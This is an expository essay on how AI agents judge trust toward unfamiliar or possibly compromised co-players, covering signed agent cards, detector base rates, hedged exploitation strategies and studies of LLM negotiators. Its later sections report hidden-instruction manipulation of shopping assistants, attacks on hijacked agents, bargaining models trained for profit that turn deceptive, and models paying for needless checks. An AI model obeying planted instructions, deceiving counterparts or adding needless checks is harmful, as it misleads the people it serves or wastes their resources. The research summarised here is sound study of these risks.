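A co-player can also identify itself with an agent card, a file in which its operator lists its name, provider, skills and network address. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, uses these cards to let agents from different companies find and contact one another. Anyone can write a false card, so operators can add a digital signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed the card and that nobody has altered it since. If the agent reading the card trusts that the key belongs to a particular company, it knows which company vouches for the card and whom to complain to.

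Telling an agent its co-player's name can make an unfamiliar co-player familiar before the first move, because the agent then knows what behaviour to expect. Choi and colleagues tested this by having one model explain maths problems to another. Telling the first model the second one's name raised the accuracy of weaker partners by up to 10%, apparently because the explanations became more structured. Stronger partners gained almost nothing. Names can also help an agent exploit its co-player. In another experiment, models wrote answers for an AI judge, and most won more often when they knew which model was judging.

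But a signed card only proves who made a statement, and the statement may be wrong, for instance about which model the agent runs. Wang, Xie and colleagues note that a provider, or an intermediary that passes requests along, can advertise one model and quietly use another. Their program therefore reports whether the agent's behaviour supports such a claim, contradicts it or matches no registered model. They also mention research in which a provider trained a weaker model to imitate another model's behavioural fingerprint. Cryptographic records of how a service handled a request can give stronger evidence about the model, but they don't show how it will behave.

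Most services seem to use the model they advertise. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a test that asks for one-word answers, such as the name of a colour or a fruit, and correctly identifies the model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Of 96 services tested, 92 matched the model they claimed to use. The other four may also use the models they claim, since at that accuracy the test would misidentify about seven of 96 services even if all the claims were true.

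Even the expected model can behave in an unfamiliar way. Its answers can change when a provider adds instructions, compresses the model or changes how long it reasons. The program that connects a model to its tools can also affect its behaviour, so LIDAR needs separate reference runs for each program. In the *CAPTA* experiments, one of these programs warned the model that outside content was untrustworthy. With ten questions, the identifier recognised Claude Sonnet 5 only 67% of the time in that program, compared with 90% to 100% in the three others. The task can also change a model's answers. When Yan and colleagues asked MiniMax M3 to choose a museum exhibit, it most often chose dinosaurs, but during a task about flights it chose something related to space nine times out of ten.

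A credential also stays valid when an attacker corrupts the agent's memory or feeds it false tool results. The Waymo that turned into the wrong lane in Austin was clearly a Waymo, but the Cybercab couldn't have predicted the turn from that.

An agent can therefore use a verified identity to set its prior, and then keep testing the co-player's behaviour. Suppose a valid credential shows that the co-player in the 20-round game belongs to a particular fleet. Intruders have taken over one in 100 of the fleet's members, and these cooperate 65% of the time, while the rest cooperate 90% of the time. The agent starts with a 1% probability that its co-player is compromised. After 13 cooperations and seven defections, that probability is about 49%, even though the credential is still valid.

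## When should suspicion make an agent cautious, and what should it then do?

In the fleet example, seven defections in 20 rounds raised the probability that the co-player was compromised from 1% to 49%, but our agent should still trust it. Trusting a co-player that cooperates with probability q earns an average of 5q − 10(1 − q) per round, which is more than the 1 from caution when q is above the earlier threshold of about 73%. This co-player cooperates either 90% or 65% of the time, and the two possibilities are almost equally likely. It will therefore cooperate in the next round with probability 0.78, so trusting it earns about 1.7 on average.

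In general, if trusting gains G when the co-player cooperates and loses L when it defects, and caution earns C, the threshold probability of cooperation for trusting is (L + C)/(L + G). If our agent lost 100 points from a defection instead of 10, the threshold would be 96%, and it should be cautious even with the familiar type that cooperates 90% of the time.

How much suspicion justifies caution also depends on how a compromised co-player would behave. If it would cooperate 65% of the time, caution is better only when the probability of compromise exceeds 67%. If it would always defect, a probability above 19% is enough. An alarm that only signals unfamiliarity doesn't show how often the co-player will cooperate, so the agent also needs an estimate of how strangers behave. If past strangers have cooperated 85% of the time, it should trust the next one until it has evidence to the contrary.

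### Why most alarms may not justify caution

Suppose 1% of co-players are harmful, and a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 co-players, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so a flagged co-player is harmful with probability 95/590, or about 0.16. Becoming cautious after every flag helps the agent in 95 cases and hurts it in 495, so it is worthwhile only if the loss avoided is more than 495/95, or about 5.2, times the loss caused by needless caution.

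In the 20-round game, caution lowers our agent's payoff by 2.5 per round with a co-player that cooperates 90% of the time, and raises it by 11 per round with one that always defects. The gain is 4.4 times the loss, which is too low a ratio to justify caution, so the agent should keep trusting after the alarm, even though the alarm made a harmful co-player 16 times as likely. If 2% of co-players were harmful, the required ratio would fall to 2.6 and the agent should become cautious.

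Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few harmful co-players. Raising the detection rate to 100% lowers the required ratio only from 5.2 to 4.95, but halving the false alarm rate lowers it to 2.6. Axelsson (2000) made this point about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He imagined a system that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even if a detector caught all 20, its false alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

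Tests of detectors often include so many attacks that they hide how many alarms would be false in practice. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of the detectors they tested had an AUC of 0.879, but if 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alarms for every true one. Changing only the share of harmless sessions that resembled attacks moved the proportion of correct alarms between 3.9% and 11.7%. At those rates, the benefit of caution after a true alarm would have to be about 8 to 25 times the loss from caution after a false one. Harmless strangers could have the same effect on our agent's detector, so an alarm probably becomes weaker evidence of harm when another company launches its cars in a city.

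### The best guaranteed payoff

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent whose test has rejected its model of a co-player can try another model or resort to a default strategy. Such a default is a fallback policy, the cautious behaviour an agent switches to when it no longer trusts its model. Their example is maximin, which chooses the policy with the best worst case:

v = max over π of [min over b of U(π, b)]

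Here π is our agent's policy, b is an action by the co-player, U(π, b) is our agent's expected payoff, and v is the highest payoff the agent can guarantee itself. In the 20-round game, an agent that trusts with probability x earns 1 − 11x per round if the co-player defects. This worst-case payoff is highest when x is 0, so v is 1.

Maximin needs no model of the co-player, so it suits an opponent the agent can't predict. It also works from the first round, as McCracken and Bowling (2004) point out in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*. It is most attractive in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent wants the agent to do badly. Even there, it may earn less than the agent could by exploiting the opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, the maximin policy is to choose at random. A program that did this came 20th out of 25 in a tournament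 McCracken and Bowling describe.

### Hedging against a wrong model

A best response relies completely on what the agent has learned about its co-player, all of which maximin ignores. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured the risk of using a best response in two-player poker. They trained a program to exploit a weak opponent called A60, and it won 2.17 small bets per hand. Against another weak program it lost 0.701 per hand, almost as much as a player who folds every hand. A program close to the equilibrium strategy, which is maximin in a zero-sum game, won only 0.093 per hand from A60 but didn't lose to any of the seven opponents it faced.

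Their compromise, the restricted Nash response, assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. In a zero-sum game, our agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

p × U(π, m) + (1 − p) × [min over b of U(π, b)]

where m is the model. At p = 0 this is maximin, and at p = 1 it is the best response to the model. Johanson and colleagues give the example of a program whose designer has probably made small improvements since the agent last met it. The agent might expect the new version to play 75% of hands as before, and set p to 0.75.

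We can apply the same formula to the 20-round game by treating defection as the worst case. Suppose our agent can also offer a small deal, which earns 3 if the co-player cooperates and loses 2 if it defects. The model is the 90% type and p is 0.8.

| Action | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects | Average if the model is right | Hedged score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 5 | −10 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
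| Small deal | 3 | −2 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Caution | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The small deal is the hedged response, and its score is 0.8 × 2.5 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. It is the best choice when p is between 2/3 and 8/9. The agent should be cautious if p is below that range and trust if p is above it.

The choice of p also limits the possible loss. Since maximin never scores below v on this formula, the hedged response can't either. Its loss relative to v is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times its gain if the model is right. At p = 0.5, the loss can't exceed the gain. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021), which adapts the idea to larger games, reports that the possible loss at p = 0.5 rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

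Hedging makes sense when the agent has a useful but doubtful model of its co-player. But the agent shouldn't simply use its posterior as p, because the posterior for one known type can be close to 1 even when the co-player matches none of them.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Another approach lets the agent take larger risks after its opponent has made mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes a method that Ganzfried and Sandholm introduced in 2015 for repeated zero-sum games. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and keeps a running total of "gifts", the expected payoff it has received above the guaranteed value. It may use a riskier strategy if the worst expected loss is no larger than that total.

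For example, suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that loses a point to everything. Our agent normally chooses at random among the three ordinary moves, which guarantees an average of zero. If the opponent plays the losing move once, the total rises to one point. Our agent can now risk that point by betting that the opponent will play rock next and playing paper for certain. If the opponent plays scissors instead, the agent loses the point. The total counts expected payoffs, so a lucky win while choosing at random adds nothing.

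In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the opponent can't give gifts, because every move earns the same on average against random play. The agent could therefore never safely exploit an opponent, even one that always played rock. The same is true of the original 20-round game, because caution earns exactly 1 whatever the co-player does. The total would stay at zero, so our agent would never trust anyone.

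McCracken and Bowling's method avoids this by giving the agent an allowance to lose in every round. In the 20-round game, the worst payoff is 11 below the guaranteed one, and the allowance could be 11 in round 1, 11/2 in round 2, 11/3 in round 3 and so on. Each round, the agent adds the new allowance and the previous round's expected gain or loss to its total. In round 1 the total is 11, so the agent can trust fully. If the co-player defects, the total in round 2 is 11 + 5.5 − 11 = 5.5, enough to trust with probability 1/2. After another defection, the probability falls to 1/3. If the co-player always cooperates, the total keeps growing and the agent keeps trusting.

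Over 20 rounds, the agent's expected total can fall at most 39.6 points below what it would earn by always being cautious, compared with a possible 220 points for an agent that always trusts. The average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, but that does not help if one early defection causes a crash.

These methods also need a baseline for measuring losses. An exact equilibrium is usually infeasible to compute in large games, so Jeary and Turrini use the worst-case result of the agent's ordinary strategy. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) likewise argue that the traditional standard of safety is too strict, because the ordinary strategy may itself be exploitable.

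### Changing gradually or all at once

If our agent can only trust or be cautious, it maximises its expected payoff by trusting when the cooperation rate is above 73% and being cautious when it is below. Mistakes close to this threshold lose little. At a rate of 70%, for example, trusting earns 0.5, while caution earns 1. Frequent switching can do more damage, since it may confuse the co-player. The agent can avoid this with two thresholds, becoming cautious when its estimate of the rate falls below 68% and trusting again only when it rises above 78%.

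The small deal makes gradual caution worthwhile because it is the best choice when the co-player cooperates 60% to 80% of the time. Caution is better below that range, and full trust is better above it. With the 65% cooperator, the small deal earns 1.25 per round, compared with 1 for caution and −0.25 for full trust. Similarly, a driver can slow down or leave a longer gap without stopping.

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, compared gradual and abrupt methods in a small version of poker. Both started from an equilibrium strategy. In a tenth of hands, the abrupt method tried to exploit a suspected weakness, and it switched to a full best response once its winnings confirmed the weakness. The gradual method raised p in steps as evidence accumulated. Before each step, it calculated the new strategy's worst expected loss and rejected the strategy if that loss exceeded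 0.15 chips per hand.

In the last fifth of the 800 hands, the gradual method gained an average of 0.209 chips per hand across 24 opponents, while the abrupt method gained 0.034. The abrupt method lost chips overall to three opponents because it kept losing chips on inconclusive trials.

A third method played the full best response half the time and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. It gained slightly more, 0.227, but an opponent that knew its strategy could have won up to 2.04 chips per hand from it. Gradual caution therefore works better when the agent moderates each action than when it switches at random between the two strategies. Li and Huang could calculate the worst case exactly because the game is small. That wouldn't be possible in city traffic.

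An agent can also start out cautious and relax as it learns. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's, and exploits the opponent only when it has enough observations. In the 20-round game, our agent could trust only when it was 95% confident that the cooperation rate was above 73%. After 18 cooperations in 20 rounds, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was above 72%, so it would stay cautious. After 27 in 30, it could be 95% confident that the rate was above 76%, so it would trust. If the co-player really was the 90% type, the agent would have lost 50 points by being cautious in the first 20 rounds alone.

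### Watching, asking or leaving

An agent can respond to an alarm with temporary caution rather than a permanent change of policy. Suppose our agent's detector has raised an alarm, the co-player is harmful with probability 0.16, harmful co-players always defect, and ten rounds remain. Constant caution would earn 10 points, and constant trust about 13. If the agent is cautious for one round and then trusts the co-player only if it cooperated, the expected total is 27. One cooperation is enough to clear the co-player because a harmful one would never cooperate.

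This works only if a cautious agent can still see how the co-player behaves. A car that keeps well back may never learn whether another car would have yielded. If the agent must take risks to learn, it can apply the same limits to its probes as to its other actions. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) requires every strategy a poker agent uses, including those for gathering information, to keep its guaranteed payoff within a fixed distance of the ordinary strategy's. For computer networks, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies based on waiting, as an alternative to acting on every alarm or ignoring them all.

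Asking a person makes sense when evidence arrives slowly or a single mistake would do serious damage. In the ten-round example, a person who could identify the co-player immediately would raise the expected total to 31, only 4 points more than watching for one round. People also tire of false alarms, which make up 84% of the alarms in our example. Axelsson cites studies of power stations and factories which suggest that most operators would stop trusting a system if half its alarms were false.

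Requests for human help may also come all at once. When a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars were supposed to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. According to a company statement quoted by Stanford CIS, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests delayed some replies. Many cars stopped at intersections. A fleet could face a similar surge if many of its cars met the same unfamiliar vehicles on the same day.

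Withdrawing is the best response when the agent can expect to gain more elsewhere than by staying in the encounter, as with the saboteur that makes it impossible to score in the coin game. The agent must also still be able to withdraw. A car can avoid a blocked street before turning into it, but after it turns in, another car may block its way out.

### Objections to caution

One objection to caution is that no action may be safe. After the San Francisco power cut, Fortune (2025) quoted the driverless-car safety specialist Philip Koopman asking what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warned that stopped cars could delay emergency crews. Maximin can't help if every action has the same worst case. *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017)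 describes games in which an opponent has a move that hurts the agent whatever the agent does. In such games, McCracken and Bowling's method treats every action as equally safe and plays the best response to its prediction.

This is a good argument against treating any one action, such as stopping, as automatically safe. Developers can instead compare the likely harm from each fallback in each situation, and have the agent act while it still has several options. Smart Cities Dive (2025) reports that Waymo responded to the power cut by first telling its cars to pull over and park, and then announcing an update to help them cross dark intersections "more decisively".

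Maximin can also forfeit all the gains from cooperation, as it does in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it means always defecting. *why you should minimax in two player zero sum games* argues for maximin by assuming two rational players with opposed interests, and says that this argument doesn't justify maximin in other games. Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues note that when interests partly coincide, a fair bargain can give both players much more than their maximin values.

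An agent can guard against harm in such games without assuming that everyone is hostile. In *Safe Equilibrium* (2022), each player assumes that the other does as much harm as it can with probability ε and otherwise pursues its own interests. If cooperating is in the co-player's interest in the 20-round game, trusting is better when ε is below 27%. Damer and Gini combine a prediction of the opponent's behaviour, an assumption that the opponent is self-interested and a limit on worst-case losses, so the agent can set how much it guards against selfishness separately from how much it guards against malice.

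A co-player may also provoke caution on purpose. A driver who knows that a robotaxi gives way to erratic cars has a reason to drive erratically. Some attacks are meant only to keep an agent from finishing its task. They accounted for 101 of the 2,294 successful hijacks in one benchmark used by Abbasi and colleagues.

If our agent became permanently cautious after two defections, a co-player could defect twice and make it earn 2.5 fewer points in every later round than it would earn from a 90% cooperator. Making the caution temporary limits this loss. Developers can also choose a fallback that doesn't reward the provocation. For example, a negotiating agent can repeat its last offer instead of making a better one.

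An agent can also drop its caution too easily, since a co-player can behave well until it is trusted. Li and Huang tested an opponent that played badly at first and then exploited the agent's response. The agent lost 0.009 chips per hand with the limit on worst-case losses and 1.25 without it.

Finally, two wary agents can keep each other from reaching a good outcome. Suppose both play the 20-round game and each thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.7. Both stay cautious and earn 1 per round, though each would earn 5 if they trusted each other. If each also reads the other's caution as a refusal to cooperate, their estimates will fall further. The robotaxis on the narrow street in Austin may have been similarly stuck, each waiting for a gap that the others were too careful to make.

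One of the agents can break the deadlock by offering a small deal. With ten rounds left, it loses 3 points compared with staying cautious if the other agent rejects the offer. If the other accepts and both then trust each other, it gains 38 points, with 2 in the first round and 4 in each of the other nine. The offer is therefore worth making if the chance of acceptance is above 3/41, or about 7%. McCracken and Bowling's allowance has a similar effect because it never reaches zero, so the agent always has some chance of trusting again.

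## Does doubt about a co-player lead to useful caution in practice?

Experiments with robots, trained teams and language models show how well agents turn doubt into caution. Doubt is useful only if it rises when the agent meets an unfamiliar co-player, it changes what the agent does, and the change improves the result. Each of these conditions can fail on its own. A self-driving car may detect that another driver is behaving oddly and drive on as before, or it may brake and cause a collision behind it. An agent may also be cautious with every co-player, in which case its caution is not a response to doubt.

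### Robots that keep their distance

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, programmed a small drone to cross a room where a person is walking. The person moves at about 1 metre per second and the drone's planned speed is at most 0.25 in each direction, so the drone has to plan ahead. Its model assumes that the person is heading for a known goal by the shortest route, and gives each possible step u the probability

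P(u) = e^(βQ(u)) / Σ e^(βQ(u′))

where Q(u) measures how well the step serves the goal and the sum runs over all possible steps u′. Researchers usually interpret β as the person's rationality. Fisac and colleagues interpret it as the drone's confidence in its own model. If β is high, the drone expects a nearly straight walk. If β is close to zero, it treats all directions as about equally likely.

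The drone uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which of about ten values β has. Suppose there are only two values, 10 and 0.05, that are equally likely at first, and that steps towards the goal, sideways and backwards have Q values of 0, −1 and −2. A step towards the goal favours the higher β by less than three to one, but a sideways step favours the lower one by more than 7,000 to one. Doubt therefore rises much faster than confidence. Between observations, the drone also spreads its belief slightly more evenly across the values, which lets it regain confidence later.

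The drone then predicts where the person might be at each future moment and rejects any position where the chance of a collision is above 1%. Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive drone with two others, one with β fixed at 10 and the other at 0.05.

In one setting, people walked around a coffee spill that wasn't in the drone's model. The adaptive drone generally stayed farther from them than the other two did, and it reached its goal sooner. In another setting, people walked to a destination that wasn't in the model. All three drones kept similar distances from them, but the adaptive one was several seconds faster.

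When people walked straight to a known goal, the three drones did about equally well. Since neither the adaptive drone nor the low-confidence drone did worse, this setting was a weak test of how much caution hurts performance. Near the spill, the low-confidence drone was not the safest, possibly because a very vague prediction spreads the probability so thinly that few places exceed the 1% limit.

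The two fixed values were extremes, and a moderate one might have done better. The recorded walkers also couldn't react to the drone, and its planner assumes that people don't react. That assumption may be reasonable for a small drone in a large room, but two cars on a narrow street constantly react to each other.

*Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) partly addresses this. Its robot infers from a person's movements whether they are paying attention to the danger, and takes into account that people predict what robots will do. Ignoring those predictions made the encounters significantly less efficient. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) aims to speed up confidence-based prediction.

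### Teams with a compromised member

A drone can avoid one unpredictable walker, but a member of a team has to rely on at least one teammate. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) trained teams in which an attacker may control any one member for a whole game. ("Byzantine" describes a component that can fail in any way, including by turning hostile.) Agents don't know whether a given teammate is cooperative or compromised.

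An agent would need to know its teammates' policies to apply Bayes' rule. Li and colleagues instead gave each agent a neural network that uses the agent's own observations and actions to estimate which team members are compromised. During training, the network learns from the correct answers. The agent's policy uses these estimates to choose actions, while an attacker learns to minimise the team's reward.

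The most informative comparison is with a version that lacks these estimates and prepares for an average of all possible attackers. Li and colleagues tested both in a simple matrix game, a foraging game and a StarCraft battle of four marines against three. In StarCraft, they attacked each of the four marines in each of five training runs, 20 attacks in all. In all three games, the team with estimates scored close to the maximum possible under attack, and about as well as a team told who was compromised.

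The team without estimates did worse than the team with them. In one battle, its compromised marine advanced, and two half-healthy marines retreated as if help were coming. This exposed a weaker marine, which the enemy killed immediately. The team with estimates kept concentrating its fire and moved its healthy marines forward to protect the wounded ones.

Li and colleagues also tested random actions, attackers trained against other teams, and corrupted observations, which the team with estimates had never encountered in training. Averaged over all the types of disruption, that team scored 5.81% more than the other methods in the matrix game, 5.88% more in foraging and 25.45% more in StarCraft.

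With no attacker, the team scored about as well as one trained by a standard method, so suspicion did little harm among uncompromised teammates. By contrast, blinding the victim in Gleave and colleagues' running game helped it against the adversary but hurt it against a normal opponent. However, the teammates in Li and colleagues' study had all trained together, and the study didn't test a harmless stranger with different conventions. The network has no category for such a stranger, so it would have to treat it as cooperative, compromised or something in between.

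They also prove that, far enough into a game, a policy based on updated beliefs does at least as well against the worst attacker as one based only on the prior. Like other guarantees for type-based reasoning, this one requires the true type to be in the known set.

A team can also protect itself without identifying its compromised members. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) describes a central learner that does this and assumes nothing about how those members play. Its expected regret, the total reward it loses relative to a benchmark, grows roughly with the square root of the number of games, so the average loss per game shrinks towards zero. This guarantee is useful over many games but offers little protection to a car that meets a stranger only once.

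### Asking for help and sharing surprise

An agent in doubt can also let someone else decide. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), a robot uses a language model to plan how to carry out instructions. Suppose someone asks it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. The language model gives each possible action a score, and a conformal method uses earlier examples to determine which actions are plausible. The robot acts if there is only one plausible action, but if both bowls are plausible, it asks which one the person means.

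Doubt leads directly to caution here, but the doubt is about what an instruction means. The robot could be certain which bowl a person wants and still know nothing about how that person will move around the kitchen. The robot also relies on whoever answers it to be helpful.

Agents can learn when to ask for help. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores an agent's requests for help using F1, which combines the share of necessary questions it asks with the share of its questions that are useful. After training on 120 tasks, a model improved on both measures in 30 new tasks and solved more of them. The researchers ran the experiment separately for database queries and software engineering, and training on either one improved the model's questions in the other. This suggests that recognising missing information is partly a general skill, but the experiment doesn't show whether that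 skill extends to recognising an unfamiliar co-player.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder problem. The agent never interacts with an expert during training. After deployment, it must decide in a changed environment when to act alone and when to hand control to an expert. Getting help is penalised, so the agent can't solve the problem by always handing over control.

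An agent can also warn its teammates. *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two simulated warehouse robots. Each robot predicts its next observation and sends its partner a compressed version of the difference between the prediction and what it observes. It can combine this with a second message that it learned to send because doing so raises its reward. The table shows the average number of shelves delivered per episode.

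| Messages | Training warehouse | More delivery points | Shelves moved towards the walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.16 | 2.04 | 1.34 |
| Learned from reward | 2.12 | 2.04 | 1.33 |
| Surprise | 2.21 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| Both | 2.51 | 2.29 | 1.45 |

Sharing surprise alone didn't help in the new warehouses. Combining the two messages raised deliveries by 12% and 8% there, but by 16% in the training warehouse, so the messages may have improved coordination generally, not just the response to surprises. The robots also had some extra training in each new warehouse before the test, and they already knew their partners. A robot that meets a strange co-player would have to warn its teammates before anyone could retrain them.

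### Language models in contests and markets

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest about cooperating with strangers. Twenty-five teams submitted agents without knowing the final scenarios or co-players. The agents haggled over fruit, negotiated an alliance between villages, organised a strike, chose a pub with friends and played social dilemmas on a reality show. Some agents were in the majority, and others joined an established group. The organisers also included some groups that offered no opportunity to cooperate, to see whether agents would adapt.

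Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from the lowest possible score to the highest. Only five did significantly better than a simple baseline agent. Having to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points in each case. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the development scenarios, which may mean they had tailored the agents to those scenarios.

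An agent that did well with one set of strangers could do badly with another. The agent that ranked first in the main evaluation came last when the six finalists played one another, behind the baseline agent. Small differences in ranking can be due to chance, but this drop was large. The scores don't show why an agent failed, which may have been because it trusted hostile co-players, distrusted friendly ones or lost track of its task. All the agents also used Gemma 2, a small language model from 2024, so the results may not apply to today's models.

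In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) tested manipulation more directly. They built a simulated market in which AI assistants buy meals or building services for customers from AI agents that represent businesses. Some businesses used one of five tactics: false credentials, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, and mild and strong versions of a hidden instruction telling the assistant what to buy. In a control condition, the descriptions were honest.

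Resistance to manipulation varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, but when given the strong hidden instructions, it made an average of 1.6 out of 3 possible payments to manipulative restaurants. GPT-4o and two smaller models, when given hidden instructions, often sent all their payments to manipulative businesses. Newer models may do better.

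An assistant may resist a false claim about awards because it doubts that claim or because it ignores all claims about awards. To tell which, researchers would need to include businesses with genuine awards and check whether the assistant gave them credit. Bansal and colleagues didn't include this condition, so their experiment doesn't show what harm resistance does when the business is honest.

The assistants were also careless about comparing offers. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never the third. This does no harm if all the offers are equally good, but it leaves the assistant with nothing to compare a suspicious offer with. Showing the assistants more businesses didn't reliably help. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted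 only a few businesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this didn't improve its results.

### Knowing whom to distrust

Some co-players become deceptive without anyone intending it. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that training language models to bargain for higher profits made them more deceptive. In one example, a seller willing to accept $1.29 asks for $1.95 and calls this a "fair price".

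Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested whether agents can identify such a counterpart and act on what they know. Five language-model agents negotiate a series of projects. Each project has five issues, such as where to build and how much compensation to pay, with four options per issue. A deal needs four of the five votes. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail. Honest agents sometimes reject deals too, and some bargain hard, so a rejection alone doesn't show that an agent is the saboteur.

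After each game, every agent gives each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1. In one version, the agent counts positive and negative signs, such as making a compromise or withdrawing support without explanation. The program combines these counts with discounted evidence from earlier games and calculates the score as

trust = (positive + 1) / (positive + negative + 2)

An agent with no record starts at 0.5. An agent with a total of one positive sign and three negative ones scores 2/6, or 0.33. In two other versions, the language model judges the agents by a fixed list of criteria or by its own criteria.

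The agents identified the saboteur within a few games but often didn't make good use of that knowledge. Agents with scores didn't reach significantly more agreements than agents without them unless the instructions explained how to use the scores. With that guidance, the agreement rate rose by up to 23 percentage points.

Sarker and colleagues call the lost agreements the trust–agreement gap. It is the difference between a model's agreement rate and the highest rate that any instructions could produce with the same trust scores. Nobody can test every instruction, but any instruction that raises the agreement rate sets a minimum for the gap. If agents agree in 60% of games and a new instruction raises this to 80%, the gap is at least 20 points, and better use of the same scores could have prevented at least half of the failures.

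Two features of the experiment make the benefit harder to interpret. First, agents without trust scores began each game with no information from earlier ones, so part of the gain may come from having any memory of those games. Second, an agreement isn't always a success, and an agent that accepts bad deals to keep the talks going isn't showing much caution. In baseline games, GPT-5.4 Mini without extended reasoning reached an agreement 99.5% of the time, but the rate of agreements that left some party below its own minimum was 67.8%.

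*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) makes a similar distinction in two-party negotiations, between understanding the other side and bargaining well. It measures whether an agent's offers move towards what it believes the other side wants, and whether the agent gets something it values in return. An agent that only makes concessions may understand its counterpart well and still be easy to exploit.

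An agent's statements about trust are weak evidence of how it will act. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) tests this directly with the Trust Game, in which a player sends money to a partner, the amount triples, and the partner decides how much to return. The researchers ask a model to forecast how much it will send over several rounds, then compare the forecast with its choices against partners who follow fixed strategies. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models* (2025) likewise distinguishes explicit measures of trust from implicit ones. It also mentions research on games with hidden roles, such as Werewolf, in which larger models were better at deceiving others but also easier to deceive.

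### The price of checking too much

Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, also measured the opposite mistake. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to delegate a job, pay for a check, help the partner or take over. Each scenario specifies how the partners can behave and what everything costs, so they could calculate the best decision at each point exactly. The table gives excess cost as a percentage of the difference between the best and the worst choice.

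| Model | Best choices | All three choices best | Average excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 0.22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 3.72% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 2.96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 1.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 6.68% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 5.19% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 7.99% |

Most models changed their behaviour in the right direction but often went too far. In one scenario, the cheapest policy is to keep a basic contract after a partner succeeds and switch to a performance-based one after a failure. Gemini and Claude Sonnet chose the performance-based contract after a success and a guaranteed one after a failure. Both models correctly chose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they paid for too much in each case.

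The models also tested partners too often. In 32 scenarios, the best first decision was to skip an available test of a partner, but Claude Sonnet paid for a test in 29 of them and Gemini in 26. Together, the seven models ran unnecessary tests in 108 of 224 such decisions, or nearly half. Of these tests, 61 couldn't have reduced later costs even if they had been free.

A single unnecessary test may do little harm. In one example, a test costs 0.30 and reduces later losses by only 0.046, so running it raises the total expected cost from 10.009 to 10.262, or about 2.5%. An agent that meets thousands of ordinary partners would incur this extra cost repeatedly, and most of its doubts would be unfounded if harmful partners were rare. Testing less would not always help, though, because testing was the better choice in 42 other scenarios, and Claude Haiku skipped some of those tests.

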